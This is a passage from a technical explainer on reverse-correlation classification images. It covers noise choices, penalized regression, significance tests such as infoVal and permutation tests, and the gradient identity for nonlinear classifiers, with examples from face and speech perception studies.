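| 0.5 | 20% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 33% | 2 |
| 2 | 44% | 5 |

The relation changes when one answer is more common than the other, but the same reasoning applies. The answers of Ahumada's observer CS differed on 28% of the pairs without the Gabor patch and 24% of the pairs with it. For these rates, the linear model gives ratios of about 1.3 and 0.9, respectively. A linear classifier with constant internal noise would have the same ratio in both cases. The difference between 28% and 24% is roughly two and a half standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance alone.

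Repeating stimuli also reveals a limit on how well any template can predict an observer's answers. If an observer answers differently the second time on 28% of repeated stimuli, no model can predict more than about 83% of that observer's answers. Experimenters should judge a template's accuracy against this ceiling rather than 100%.

Showing a noise field a second time reveals less about the template than showing a new one. The 1975 experiment presented one set of 400 sounds eight times, probably because computing power was limited. Osses and colleagues instead used 3,200 different sounds.

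### Regression with a penalty

To average pixels in blocks, the experimenter must fix the size and position of the blocks in advance. Penalized regression is more flexible. It keeps all the weights but favours the kinds of template the experimenter considers plausible.

Without a penalty, a generalized linear model with many weights overfits, meaning it fits chance features of the data along with real ones. With more weights than trials, some template will generally reproduce every answer, even if the listener answered at random, but it will predict answers to new sounds poorly. Osses and colleagues show overfitting for a listener who labelled 4,000 noisy recordings as "aba" or "ada". They described each noise by 5,504 values, one for each combination of time and frequency, and their unpenalized fit gave an image too noisy to interpret.

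The penalized model chooses the weights that minimize

−log(likelihood) + λ × penalty

The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the listener's answers, so the first term is small when the model fits well. The second term is small when the template has the expected form. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

A smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighbouring weights. It is based on the assumption that the template changes gradually. Varnet and colleagues used this penalty in their "aba" and "ada" experiment, with one λ for changes over time and another for changes over frequency.

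A sparseness penalty adds up the absolute sizes of the weights and assumes that most of them are zero. Suppose the data alone would give two weights the values 0.3 and 2. In the simplest case, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.5, from each and stops at zero, which leaves 0 and 1.5. A penalty on the squared sizes would instead divide both by the same number, so neither would become zero. FastACI builds the template from smooth bumps of several widths and applies the sparseness penalty to the sizes of the bumps. This assumes that the listener uses a few compact regions of the sound.

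Experimenters usually choose λ by cross-validation. They divide the trials into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine and test its predictions on the tenth, then repeat until each part has served as the test. They choose the λ that gives the best predictions. If λ is too small, the model overfits, and if it is too large, the penalty flattens the template.

The differences in accuracy that guide the choice of λ can be small. For one listener in Varnet and colleagues' study, the model predicted 49% to 53% of responses correctly, depending on λ. That listener answered "aba" on 52% of trials, so always predicting "aba" would have done almost as well as the best template. Predictions were poor partly because this version of the model ignored which word the listener had heard. With fewer than 6,000 trials, accuracy peaked at several values of λ, and the best one became hard to identify.

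Varnet and colleagues considered 6,000 trials enough for a reliable image, because its correlation with the image from all 10,000 trials was about 0.8. This is weak evidence, since the two images share most of their data. With plain averaging, even random answers would give an expected correlation of about 0.77, the square root of 6,000/10,000. Osses and colleagues also criticize this measure, because the correlation must reach 1 once all the trials are included, even if the final image is inaccurate.

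The study therefore added a second measure based on the known cue, the second formant at the start of the second syllable. This measure is the mean squared weight at the cue divided by the mean squared weight in the silence after that syllable, which should carry no information. The study applied the measure to data from twelve listeners, each of whom completed 4,000 trials with each of three types of noise.

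Below about 2,400 trials, only simple correlation gave a usable image, with a ratio between 1 and 3. Selecting λ for the penalized fits was unreliable. With more trials, the smoothness penalty doubled the ratio relative to simple correlation, and the sparseness penalty multiplied it by 12 or more.

However, the measure favours the sparse method. A penalty that sets weights to zero shrinks the mean squared weight in the silent region, which raises the ratio even if the weights elsewhere are no more accurate. Osses and colleagues also note that the assumption of compact regions suits these consonants particularly well. If a listener used a faint cue spread over the whole sound, the same penalty could remove much of the template.

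A simulated listener with a known template can show whether the analysis itself creates a pattern. Varnet and colleagues simulated a listener that based its answers on the difference between the two words' spectrograms. They ran it for 10,000 trials and applied the same kind of analysis they used for the human listeners. Its image was strongest around the start of the first formant, where the two words differ most in energy. The human images were strongest around the second formant, so the smoothing in the analysis could not have produced that pattern by itself.

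### Testing single pixels

The simplest test divides the value of each pixel in the classification image by its standard error to give a z-score. When the image is the difference of two averages, the standard error is σ√(1/n_A + 1/n_B), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise at each pixel, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of trials with each answer. If a pixel has no effect on the classifier's answers, its z-score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and lies outside ±1.96 in 5% of experiments.

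Testing every pixel in this way produces many false positives. If a classifier answered at random, about 39 of 784 pixels, or 7,500 of 150,528, would pass the 5% test. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 4.0 for the small image and 5.1 for the large one, and keeps the chance of any false positive in the image to about 5%.

The correction makes weak weights hard to detect. Suppose a classifier without internal noise gives equal weight to all 784 pixels and labels 10,000 fields of pure noise. Each pixel then has an expected z-score of 2.85, so only about one pixel in eight passes the threshold of 4.0, even though the whole classification image has a cosine of 0.94 with the template. If the classifier used only a square of 7 by 7 pixels, each of those pixels would have an expected z-score of 11.4, and all 49 would pass.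 A map of significant pixels can therefore make a broad template look patchy, and a pixel that fails the test may still have weight.

Penalized estimates do not have such a simple standard error, so experimenters can use a permutation test instead. They repeatedly shuffle the answers among the trials and recompute the image. Shuffling breaks any link between noise and answer, so the resulting images show what chance produces. If experimenters smooth these images the same way as the real one, the images will also contain the blobs that smoothing makes out of noise.

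Varnet and colleagues shuffled the answers 500 times and marked weights that differed from zero at p < 0.005. With 1,380 weights, about seven would pass that threshold by chance. The fastACI toolbox uses 100 shuffles by default and returns, for each weight, the range containing the middle 90% of the shuffled values. With 5,504 weights, about 550 would fall outside their ranges by chance. The toolbox does not correct for multiple comparisons, because the right correction depends on the hypothesis. Osses and colleagues advise experimenters to add their own unless they are testing a single weight or region chosen in advance.

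One common correction uses the largest absolute weight in each shuffled image. The threshold is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for correlations between neighbouring weights, so it is less strict for smooth images.

Repeating the experiment with new stimuli also helps rule out chance patterns. Osses and colleagues compared three experiments in which the same person distinguished different recordings of "aba" and "ada", over 4,000, 5,000 and 10,000 trials. The pattern at the second formant appeared in all three. Weaker weights elsewhere varied, which they attribute to the listener using different cues in different recordings. Sampling error could also explain some of this variation.

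### Testing smoothed images

Smoothing an image before testing it can reveal weak weights that extend over many pixels. Averaging over 5-by-5-pixel squares reduces the standard error of white noise to a fifth. In the example with 784 equal weights, this would raise the expected z-score from 2.85 to about 14. If the weights changed sign within a square, smoothing would cancel them.

Neighbouring pixels of a smoothed image are no longer independent, so the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary. In 2005, Chauvin, Worsley and colleagues published two tests for smooth classification images. The pixel test, which suits a small, strong feature, checks whether any individual value is too high to be due to chance. The cluster test, which suits weak weights spread over a wide area, selects the pixels above a chosen threshold, then checks whether any connected group of them is too large to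 be due to chance. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019) describe both tests and compare them with their own measure in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*.

Both tests locate the signal in the image, but the experimenter must choose the smoothing filter and, for the cluster test, the threshold. These choices reflect what the experimenter expects the template to look like. Trying several settings and reporting the clearest result raises the false positive rate above 5%.

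### Testing the whole image with infoVal

Brinkman and colleagues wanted a test without such choices for experiments in which people judge faces. Each trial typically shows the same base face twice, once with a noise pattern added and once with the same pattern inverted. The participant chooses the face that better fits a description, such as "female". The average of the chosen patterns is the classification image.

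Their measure, infoVal, uses the length of this image, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixels. Consistent choices select similar noise patterns, whose average is long, while random choices select patterns that largely cancel. To find out how long an image chance can produce, the experimenter simulates 10,000 participants who choose at random between the same pairs of stimuli. Then

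infoVal = (observed length − median simulated length) / spread of the simulated lengths

The spread is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which approximates the standard deviation but is less sensitive to extreme values. Brinkman and colleagues treat scores above 1.96 as evidence that the answers were not all random.

Brinkman and colleagues tested the measure on simulated participants who looked for the brighter of two patterns but answered a set share of trials at random. When every answer was random, between 3.0% and 5.4% of the images scored above 1.96, depending on the design, which is close to the intended 5%. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the figure would be 2.5%, because only unusually long images count. A normal table therefore gives only an approximate false-positive rate. An experimenter could avoid this problem by counting how many of the 10,000 simulated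 images are longer than the real one.

With 1,000 trials and a signal covering the whole image, infoVal detected all the simulated participants who answered half the trials at random and 56% of those who answered three quarters at random. With 300 trials, these figures fell to 79% and 18%.

Brinkman and colleagues then asked 62 students in a laboratory and 89 people online to choose the more male or the more female face on 1,000 trials. Scores averaged 3.9 in the laboratory, where 68% of participants scored above 1.96, and 2.9 online, where 54% did. In the simulations, scores of 3 to 4 corresponded to 50% to 75% random answers. Among the 67 people who repeated the task a few days later, those with higher scores tended to produce more similar images the second time, and scores explained 63% of the variation in how closely a person's two images agreed.

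The study recommends at least 500 trials per person for judgements of gender, and probably more for subtler judgements. More trials do not always help, because bored participants start to answer at random. In the simulations where the signal covered a quarter of the image, detection was almost certain with 300 trials when half the answers were random, but 74% likely with 500 trials when three quarters were random. For online studies, Brinkman and colleagues suggest recruiting more participants instead of giving each person far more than 500 trials.

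A high infoVal shows that someone answered consistently but does not identify the feature they used. A participant who ignored the instruction and always chose the brighter face would score well. A low score may be accurate if the participant has no clear mental image of what the experimenter asked for.

Detecting a signal takes far fewer trials than estimating its shape. For a linear classifier without internal noise that labels white noise with 150,528 values, about 1,700 trials give an even chance of a score above 1.96. With that many trials, the expected cosine between the classification image and the template is only 0.08, so an image can pass the test while consisting almost entirely of leftover noise.

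### Averaging by group and asking new people to rate the images

Social psychologists often average the images of a whole group and ask new participants to rate the result. Brinkman and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Dotsch and colleagues, in which Dutch participants chose the face that looked more Moroccan. The images from more prejudiced participants contained more features associated with criminality.

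Group averages can be clear even when many individual images are not. In Brinkman and colleagues' data, the laboratory and online group images correlated with each other at 0.84 for male faces and 0.87 for female faces, although nearly half of the online participants scored below 1.96.

Brinkman and colleagues say that classification images are usually validated by having new participants rate them, but they advise caution for two reasons. A rating depends on which other images the rater sees, and raters may find meaning in an image that contains only noise. Brinkman and colleagues do not measure how often this leads to a false positive, but a simple calculation shows that the rate can be high.

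Suppose two groups answered at random. Their average images would still differ by chance, and one might look slightly more hostile. Every rater sees the same two images, so adding raters does not average this difference out. If the standard deviation of these chance differences is a fifth of the standard deviation between raters, a test that treats only the raters as a sample will give a false positive in about 17% of experiments with 25 raters, 38% with 100 and 63% with 400. The one-fifth ratio is only an illustration, but whenever chance differences affect the ratings, adding raters makes a false positive more likely.

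The experimenter can avoid this by having raters judge each participant's image separately and comparing the groups with the participants as the sample. If only group averages are clear enough to rate, the experimenter can randomly reassign the participants to two groups many times and have raters judge the two average images from each reassignment. The difference between the actual groups should then be larger than nearly all the differences between the random groups.

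## How the choice of noise shapes the result

The choice of noise affects how many weights the experimenter has to estimate, and therefore how many trials the experiment needs. It also limits what can appear in the result, because an average of noise fields contains only patterns that the noise fields contained. Independent random pixels allow any pattern but require many trials. Noise that resembles a face requires far fewer, but some of the face in the result may come from the noise rather than the classifier.

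### White noise with no signal

In *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations*, Gosselin and Schyns (2003) showed observers only white noise but led them to expect the letter S. According to *Visualising mental representations* (2017), a guide to the method for social psychologists, each image had 50 by 50 pixels, and the observers reported whether they recognised an S in it. Gosselin and Schyns averaged the noise fields in which the observers reported the letter, and after 20,000 trials the average showed an S. The observers firmly believed that they had seen the letter.

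Since the images held no S, the shape in the average must have come from the observers' answers. The design doesn't fix the letter's size, position or style in advance, but it assumes that observers keep the same letter in mind over thousands of trials without seeing it.

There are eight trials per pixel. For a linear observer who uses both answers equally often, the expected cosine between the classification image and the template would be 0.91 without internal noise, and 0.85 with internal noise as strong as the external noise.

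The website cogsci.nl describes a similar experiment from 2012, in which Smith, Gosselin and Schyns had people look for faces in random noise. The averages for five participants show rough outlines of faces. If the participants had pressed keys at random in response to white noise, the averages would have been almost uniform grey.

### Noise on a base image

A base image gives the observer a face to judge from the first trial, so the noise only has to alter it slightly. In *Making the ineffable explicit*, Mangini and Biederman (2004) had observers classify faces in heavy noise as male or female, happy or unhappy, or Tom Cruise or John Travolta. The base face stayed the same throughout each task, so only the noise could make it look more male on one trial than on another.

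Observers in this kind of task choose among four answers, such as "probably male", "possibly male", "possibly female" and "probably female". Mangini and Biederman averaged only the noise fields given the two more confident answers. This discards useful trials, since a hesitant answer still carries some information about the template. A suitable weighting of all four answers gives a higher signal-to-noise ratio.

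Most social psychologists instead have participants choose between two versions of the same face, one with a noise field added and the other with its inverse. Dotsch and colleagues introduced this design in 2008 to obtain images of Moroccan and Chinese faces from a Scandinavian base face. Few noisy versions of that face would look Moroccan, so participants who judged one face at a time might never have answered "probably Moroccan". When they have to choose between two faces, every trial gives a usable answer.

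For a linear observer, the base image also cancels out. If b is the base image, the decision variables for the two faces are w·(b + n) and w·(b − n), apart from internal noise. Their difference is 2w·n, which contains neither the base image nor a criterion. The rejected noise pattern is always the negative of the chosen one, so the experimenter only needs to average the chosen patterns.

Comparing two faces can also reduce the effect of internal noise. If the internal noise is independent for the two faces, subtracting one decision variable from the other doubles the external noise but multiplies the internal noise by only 1.41. An observer whose internal noise equals the external noise on single faces would then need 1.5 times as many trials as an observer without internal noise, rather than twice as many.

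The average noise pattern is very faint, so experimenters stretch its contrast before they lay it over the base face. Because the finished picture includes the base face, it looks like a face even if the participant answered at random. Stretching each participant's pattern separately amplifies the leftover noise from people who answered inconsistently. Multiplying all the patterns by the same factor keeps those people's pictures close to the base face.

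The base face restricts what participants can express. If its mouth is closed, for example, it is hard for noise to suggest an open one. *Visualising mental representations* adds that the method has had little success with the faces of particular people, except when the base face already resembled them.

Noise can reveal features that an experimenter would not have thought to vary. In a 2012 study by Dotsch and Todorov, the classification image of a dominant face had strong contrast around its outline, while the submissive face almost blended into the background. A study using photographs or computer-generated faces would probably have missed this difference.

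Even with a base image, white noise requires too many trials to be practical for most studies. Jack, Caldara and Schyns added white noise to a face to compare how Western and East Asian participants picture emotions. They found clear differences between the groups, but each participant completed 12,000 trials.

### Noise built from gratings and Gabor patches

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph of a face usually have similar brightness, so white noise rarely looks like a change to a face. Mangini and Biederman built their noise from sinusoidal gratings, which vary smoothly between bright and dark. They divided the image into patches at five scales. One patch covers the whole image at the coarsest scale, and each finer scale has four times as many patches. Every patch contains 12 gratings, in six orientations and two phases, each with a random contrast.

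This gives 341 patches and 4,092 random contrasts, compared with 65,536 pixels in a 256 by 256 image. Social psychologists typically run 300 to 1,000 trials per participant. With 1,000 trials, the formula from the previous section gives an expected cosine of 0.10 for the pixels and 0.37 for the contrasts, if the observer is linear and has no internal noise. The second figure measures only how well the experiment recovers the observer's weights on the gratings, and excludes any part of the template that gratings can't reproduce.

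In 2014, van Rijsbergen and colleagues replaced the gratings with Gabor patches and used 16,380 contrasts. They obtained vivid images from 3,240 trials per participant, without the square edges that grating patches leave. As of 2017, nobody had tested which kind of noise works better.

Greene, Botros and colleagues (2014), in *Visual Noise from Natural Scene Statistics Reveals Human Scene Category Representations*, took the structure of their noise from photographs:

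1. They collected 4,200 photographs of streets, forests and mountains and reduced them to greyscale images of 128 by 128 pixels.
2. They approximated each photograph by a weighted sum of 1,328 Gabor patches, using ridge regression, which penalizes large weights.
3. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of weights that vary most across the photographs, and kept the first 900 components. In an online test, this was the smallest number that still let people sort pictures into the three categories as accurately as before.
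4. To make a noise image, they gave each component a random score within the range found in the photographs and added the components together.

This procedure reduces 16,384 pixels to 900 scores. Borji and Lin later used it to make noise for neural networks from images of digits, clothes and objects.

Greene and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, instead of averaging the noise by label. The algorithm started with 100 noise images. Each generation used about 250 choices, in which observers saw two images and chose the one closer to a target. The algorithm then copied the images chosen most often, mixed components from some pairs, slightly altered other images and replaced a share with new random ones. Because the final picture is the result of a search, the proof that an average is proportional to the template does not apply to it.

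In the first experiment, five observers tried to recreate each of three photographs, making 1,250 choices per photograph in about an hour. For every photograph, at least two observers produced a picture more similar to it than 95% of random noise images. In the second experiment, five people pictured a typical street instead of looking at a photograph, and stopped after 853 to 1,801 trials. For four of them, an average of 90% of the 20 photographs in the original collection most similar to their picture showed streets or rural roads. For the fifth, all 20 showed mountains.

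### Why correlated noise blurs the average

If neighbouring pixels are correlated, as in all these kinds of structured noise, the plain average no longer has the shape of the template. Suppose a classifier uses only the first of two pixels, so its template is (1, 0). The noise at each pixel has variance 1, and the two pixels have a correlation of 0.5. When the first pixel is bright enough to produce answer A, the second tends to be bright too. Without internal noise and with a criterion of 0, the difference of means is (1.596, 0.798). The second pixel seems to have half the weight of the first, although the classifier ignores it.

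In general, let Σ be the covariance matrix of the noise, a table with the variance of each pixel on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of pixels elsewhere. For Gaussian noise and a linear classifier,

difference of means = [φ(k)/(P(1 − P)·D)] · Σw

where D² is now wᵀΣw + σ_z². Each value in the classification image therefore mixes a pixel's own weight with the weights of the pixels correlated with it. Multiplying by the inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ undoes the mixing and leaves a multiple of w. In the example,

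Σ = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1] and Σ⁻¹ = [1.333, −0.667; −0.667, 1.333]

The corrected value of the first pixel is 1.333 × 1.596 − 0.667 × 0.798 = 1.596. The corrected value of the second is −0.667 × 1.596 + 1.333 × 0.798, which is zero apart from rounding. Least-squares regression makes the same correction through its factor (XᵀX)⁻¹.

For a linear classifier, a classification image can be corrected for correlated noise, so Greene and colleagues' claim that the method cannot deal with such noise is too strong. But when the pixels are strongly correlated, the correction subtracts nearly equal quantities, which magnifies the sampling error. At a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of each pixel is 15% higher than with white noise. At 0.95 it is more than three times as high, so the experiment needs about ten times as many trials to estimate the individual pixels equally well.

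If the two pixels always had the same value, Σ would have no inverse. Templates of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −1) would then produce identical answers, so no number of trials could tell them apart. Likewise, noise with 900 components in an image of 16,384 pixels gives no information about any part of the template outside those components.

The procedure in *Visualising mental representations* averages the chosen noise patterns and stretches their contrast, but does not multiply by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the noise covariance. For a linear observer, the picture is therefore the template blurred by the correlations in the noise. A smooth picture from smooth noise is weak evidence that the participant's template was smooth.

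The correction also relies on the noise being Gaussian, a condition photographs do not meet. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* shows that, in small patches of natural scenes, neither the brightness values nor the outputs of a Gabor filter follow a Gaussian distribution. That work instead estimates a neuron's preferred pattern by searching for the directions in the stimulus that carry the most information about the neuron's response.

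Even independent random pixels show small chance correlations in a finite set of images. Compton, Roop and colleagues (2022) report in *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation* that removing these correlations, called whitening, gives a better template estimate from the same number of trials.

### Random windows on an image

Bubbles, a technique that Gosselin and Schyns published in 2001, multiplies an image by random noise instead of adding noise to it. The noise is a mask that hides the picture except for a few soft-edged round windows in random positions. The observer classifies what is visible, perhaps as a happy or a neutral face. The experimenter then subtracts the average mask on error trials from the average mask on correct trials. The difference is high in regions that help the observer answer correctly, because the observer is right more often when the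 windows reveal them.

The map shows where the useful information is, but not whether the observer responds to brightness or to darkness there. Let m be the mask, with values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and g the picture, measured as a difference from the grey that covers it. The decision variable of a linear classifier is then

s = w₁g₁m₁ + w₂g₂m₂ + … + z

The mask at each pixel has an effective weight of w·g, the template's value there multiplied by the picture's. Suppose picture A is (−1, 1), with a dark pixel and a bright one, picture B is (1, −1), and the template is (−0.8, 0.6). The effective weights are then (0.8, 0.6) for picture A and (−0.8, −0.6) for picture B, where positive weights favour answer A and negative weights favour answer B. Revealing either pixel pushes the classifier towards the correct answer for both pictures, so both pixels have positive values in the map. A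 classifier with the template (0.8, 0.6) that had to distinguish (1, 1) from (−1, −1) would produce the same map, although it responds to the first pixel in the opposite way.

For a linear classifier, an experimenter who knows the pictures can recover the sign by sorting each picture's masks by answer and dividing the result by g. This doesn't work where the picture matches the grey cover, because g is zero there.

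Sorting by correctness can hide some of the classifier's weights. If a pixel is equally bright in both pictures, revealing it pushes the classifier towards the same answer each time. This makes a correct answer more likely for one picture and less likely for the other, and the two effects cancel if both pictures are equally common and the classifier is unbiased. The map therefore shows which differences between the pictures the classifier uses, while additive noise can also reveal weight on features that do not help with the task.

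The Bubbles method assumes that the observer can use separate local regions and that the chosen pictures contain the relevant features. Greene and colleagues think the method works best when the experimenter can guess those features in advance, as with emotional expressions.

### Noise inside a generative model

A generative model is a program that turns a list of numbers, called the latent, into an image. Adding noise to the latent changes whole features of the image, such as a person's apparent age or jaw shape, so every stimulus can look like a photograph.

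Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov (2022), in *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces*, used StyleGAN2, a neural network that generates realistic faces. For each of 2,484 photographs of neutral faces, they found a latent, a set of 9,216 numbers from which the network could reproduce the photograph. They then made 300 stimulus faces, each by averaging the latents of ten randomly chosen faces and adding Gaussian noise.

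Participants gave each face one of three labels, for example "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" or "neither". For each participant, Albohn and colleagues averaged the latents under each label and subtracted the "untrustworthy" average from the "trustworthy" one. This difference is a classification image made of latent numbers instead of pixels. They multiplied it by a constant between −8 and 8, added it to the "neither" average and used StyleGAN2 to generate a face from the sum.

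Eleven people took part, and the analysis excluded one who had called every face trustworthy. Trustworthy faces came out happier and more feminine, and untrustworthy ones angrier and more masculine. At the extremes, different participants' latents correlated at about 0.83 on average for masculinity and femininity, but only about 0.53 for trustworthiness. Albohn and colleagues conclude that people agree less about what a trustworthy face looks like.

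The difference between the two judgements fits that conclusion, though each group had only five people. The correlations are harder to interpret. Each participant's latent includes a "neither" average, which is probably close to the average face whatever the participant answers, so even random answers could produce a positive correlation. Albohn and colleagues point out that the correlations could also arise because single numbers in a StyleGAN2 latent often affect several features at once.

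StyleGAN2 can make a realistic face from many different latents, so a realistic picture is not evidence that the estimate is accurate. If the stimuli varied equally in all 9,216 numbers of the latent, 300 answers from a linear observer without internal noise would give an expected cosine of only 0.14 between the estimate and the true template. The real stimuli vary more in some directions than in others, and the directions with the most variation are easier to estimate. But subtracting averages also exaggerates those directions, for the same reason that correlated pixels blur a classification image.

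The model that generates the faces can influence the result. Albohn and colleagues chose neutral faces because StyleGAN2 had learned from many photographs of smiling people, and in their tests a pool with too many smiling faces produced classification images with too much of a smile. All 300 stimuli were neutral, but toothy smiles still appeared on the most trustworthy faces. They suggest that participants responded to neutral faces that happened to resemble smiling ones. Another possibility is that StyleGAN2 added the smiles when the multiplication took the latent far beyond the faces the participants had seen.

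In 2017, Zhan and colleagues reconstructed individual faces from people's memory using three-dimensional computer-generated faces, which suit particular identities better than noise on a single base face does. An experimenter can also add noise to the visual features that a recognition program computes, then convert those features back into an image.

### Fewer trials, stronger assumptions

Restricting the noise to fewer components proportionally reduces the number of trials needed. For a linear classifier without internal noise, it takes about 110,000 trials with white noise on 16,384 pixels to reach an expected cosine of 0.9 between the estimated and true templates. With 900 equally strong, independent components, it would take about 6,000.

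However, the second figure assumes that the whole template lies within the 900 components. The next table shows what happens when part of it lies outside them, for a 28-by-28-pixel image. It compares white noise with noise made from 250 equally strong, independent components, the number that Borji and Lin kept for images of digits. The two right-hand columns assume that these components contain 95% or 60% of the template's squared length.

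| Trials | White noise | Components contain 95% | Components contain 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

If the components suit the template, structured noise gives a better result than white noise up to well over 10,000 trials. If they contain only 60% of the template, white noise is slightly better by 1,000 trials, and more data cannot raise the cosine for structured noise above 0.77. A person who can complete only 300 trials might still get a better result with the badly chosen components. A neural network can label millions of images, so there is less reason to restrict the noise to a set of components.

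Structured noise also makes a meaningless result look meaningful. If a classifier answers at random, the difference between the two averages is a random mixture of noise fields. For Gaussian noise, this mixture has the same statistics as a single noise field with about 6% of the original contrast after 1,000 trials split evenly between the answers. Once the experimenter stretches the contrast, the result looks like another noise field, so it resembles a face if the noise was face-like and speckle if the noise was white.

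This effect can be large. Greene and colleagues correlated 10,000 noise images with a street photograph they had not used to build the noise. One in twenty had a correlation above 0.68, before any observer had made a choice. For white noise with the same number of pixels, that threshold would be about 0.013. The correlations are probably so high because a few coarse components account for much of the contrast in both the noise and outdoor photographs.

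Greene and colleagues searched a general collection of more than 129,000 photographs for the closest matches to the pictures of imagined streets, and 52% of those matches were streets or rural roads. They estimated a chance level of 10% by drawing photographs at random from the collection. But the noise was built partly from street photographs, so it may resemble streets more often than a random photograph does, and 10% is probably too low.

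A stricter test compared 10,000 random noise images with 20,000 street photographs and recorded each noise image's best match. The pictures from three of the five observers matched a street photograph better than 99% of the random images did. The fourth observer's picture matched better than 70% of them and the fifth's better than only 3%, so those two pictures could easily have arisen by chance.

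The more the noise resembles the target, the greater the risk that the noise itself puts the target's shape in the classification image. Borji and Lin trained an image generator on handwritten digits just long enough for its output to contain faint digit shapes, and they needed only about 100 stimuli to compute classification images. With so few stimuli, faint digits in the average might come from the generator as well as from the classifier.

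A permutation test can separate the classifier's contribution from that of the noise if the experimenter repeats every step of the analysis on shuffled labels, including any contrast stretching or multiplication of latents. The shuffled images show how face-like or digit-like a result the noise produces on its own, and the real image should resemble the target more than nearly all of them do. The comparison has to measure that resemblance, for example by correlation with a reference image or by ratings from people who do not know which image is real. InfoVal is not enough, because it measures only the length of the image.

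To check Albohn and colleagues' method, an experimenter could shuffle each participant's labels among the 300 faces and draw the results at the same extremes. If the faces from shuffled labels smiled as often as those from the real labels, the smiles would not be evidence about trustworthiness. In a genetic algorithm, each choice affects which images come next, so the experimenter would have to run the whole search again with random choices instead of shuffling the labels afterwards.

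A second check is to change the target while keeping the noise the same. In 80% of cases, Greene and colleagues could tell from an observer's final picture which of the three photographs the observer had tried to recreate, compared with 33% by chance. The noise was equally scene-like for all three photographs, so it cannot explain why the pictures differed with the target.

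## What the average means when the classifier is not linear

People and neural networks are not linear classifiers, but sorting the noise fields by the labels they gave and averaging them still produces an image. If the noise is white and Gaussian, the average noise field for a label points exactly in the direction in which changing the base image makes that label more likely fastest. This holds for any classifier.

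### The gradient identity

Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier gives label k to the image x. Without internal noise, the classifier always gives the same image the same label, so p(x) is either 1 or 0. It jumps at the boundary between k and the other labels and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is undefined at the boundary and zero elsewhere.

Adding noise removes the jump. The smoothed label probability P(b) is the average of p(b + n) over all noise fields n, which is the share of trials with base image b that get label k. Suppose a classifier assigns label A whenever the value of a single pixel is above 0. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the probability of label A rises smoothly from 16% at b = −1 to 50% at b = 0 and 84% at b = 1.

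For white Gaussian noise of variance σ², the identity is

mean of n given label k = σ² · ∇ log P(b)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels of the base image. The proof takes five steps:

1. Write the average as an integral over noisy images y = b + n. This gives P(b) = ∫ p(y) G(y − b) dy, where G(n) is the density of the noise, proportional to exp(−|n|²/2σ²).
2. The base image b appears only inside G, so only G needs differentiating. The gradient of G(y − b) with respect to b is G(y − b) · (y − b)/σ².
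3. Since y − b is the noise field n, ∇P(b) equals the average of n · p(b + n), divided by σ².
4. The factor p(b + n) keeps the trials with label k and drops the rest. The average of n · p(b + n) is therefore P(b) times the mean of n given label k.
5. Multiplying by σ² and dividing by P(b) gives σ² · ∇P(b)/P(b), which is σ² · ∇ log P(b).

The proof differentiates the bell curve of the noise, not the classifier, so it holds for hard labels. It also holds when the classifier has internal noise, as long as the internal noise is independent of the noise field. In the one-pixel example, the slope of log P at b = 0 is 0.798, which equals the mean noise for answer A in the earlier linear calculation.

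Smoothing has a similar effect on functions with a kink, such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1. *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, a study of ReLU networks by Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem, gives a formula for a ReLU's mean output when its input is Gaussian. The slope of this mean output rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the mean input increases.

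With two labels, subtracting one mean from the other gives

classification image = σ² · ∇ log(P_A/P_B)

which is the gradient of the log odds of answer A. With more than two labels, each label has its own mean image. If the noise is Gaussian but correlated, its covariance matrix Σ takes the place of σ², which is the source of the blurring that the previous section described.

### Dependence on the base image and the noise level

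For a linear classifier, P_A depends on the base image only through the weighted sum w·b, so its gradient is a multiple of w at every base image. The identity then reduces to the earlier result that the classification image is proportional to the template. Changing the base image or the noise level changes the classification image only by a scale factor.

For other classifiers, the shape of the average can also change with the noise strength. Suppose a classifier answers A when x₁ + x₂³ is positive, where x₁ and x₂ are the values of two pixels, and the base image is zero at both. When the noise is weak, x₂³ is tiny and the first pixel determines nearly every answer, but x₂³ is often the larger term when the noise is strong.

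| Standard deviation of the noise | Second pixel's value in the image ÷ first pixel's |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 |

Each ratio describes how small changes to the base image would alter the answers at the noise level used to measure it, so none is more correct than the others. SmoothGrad, a method for explaining neural networks, also averages over added noise, but it averages gradients computed inside the network instead of labels.

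The experimenter cannot always choose the noise level freely, because both labels have to occur. If a linear classifier's criterion lies five standard deviations from its mean decision variable, the rarer label appears about three times in ten million trials. Stronger noise or a base image closer to the boundary would make that label more common, but for a nonlinear classifier, either change would also alter what the classification image describes.

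### A classifier with a blank image

Suppose a classifier answers A when the absolute value of one pixel exceeds 0.674, and B otherwise. With noise of variance 1 and a base image of zero, it gives each answer on half the trials. Positive and negative values are equally common in both sets of trials, so the pixel's mean is zero in each. The classification image is therefore blank at the only pixel the classifier uses, no matter how many trials are run.

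The identity explains why. Making the base image slightly brighter brings the upper cutoff closer and moves the lower one further away. The two effects on the probability of answer A cancel, so the gradient is zero. They do not cancel at base values of 0.5 and −0.5, where the classification image is 0.78 and −0.78 respectively. An experimenter who used only one of these base images might conclude that the classifier prefers bright pixels or dark ones, depending on which image it was.

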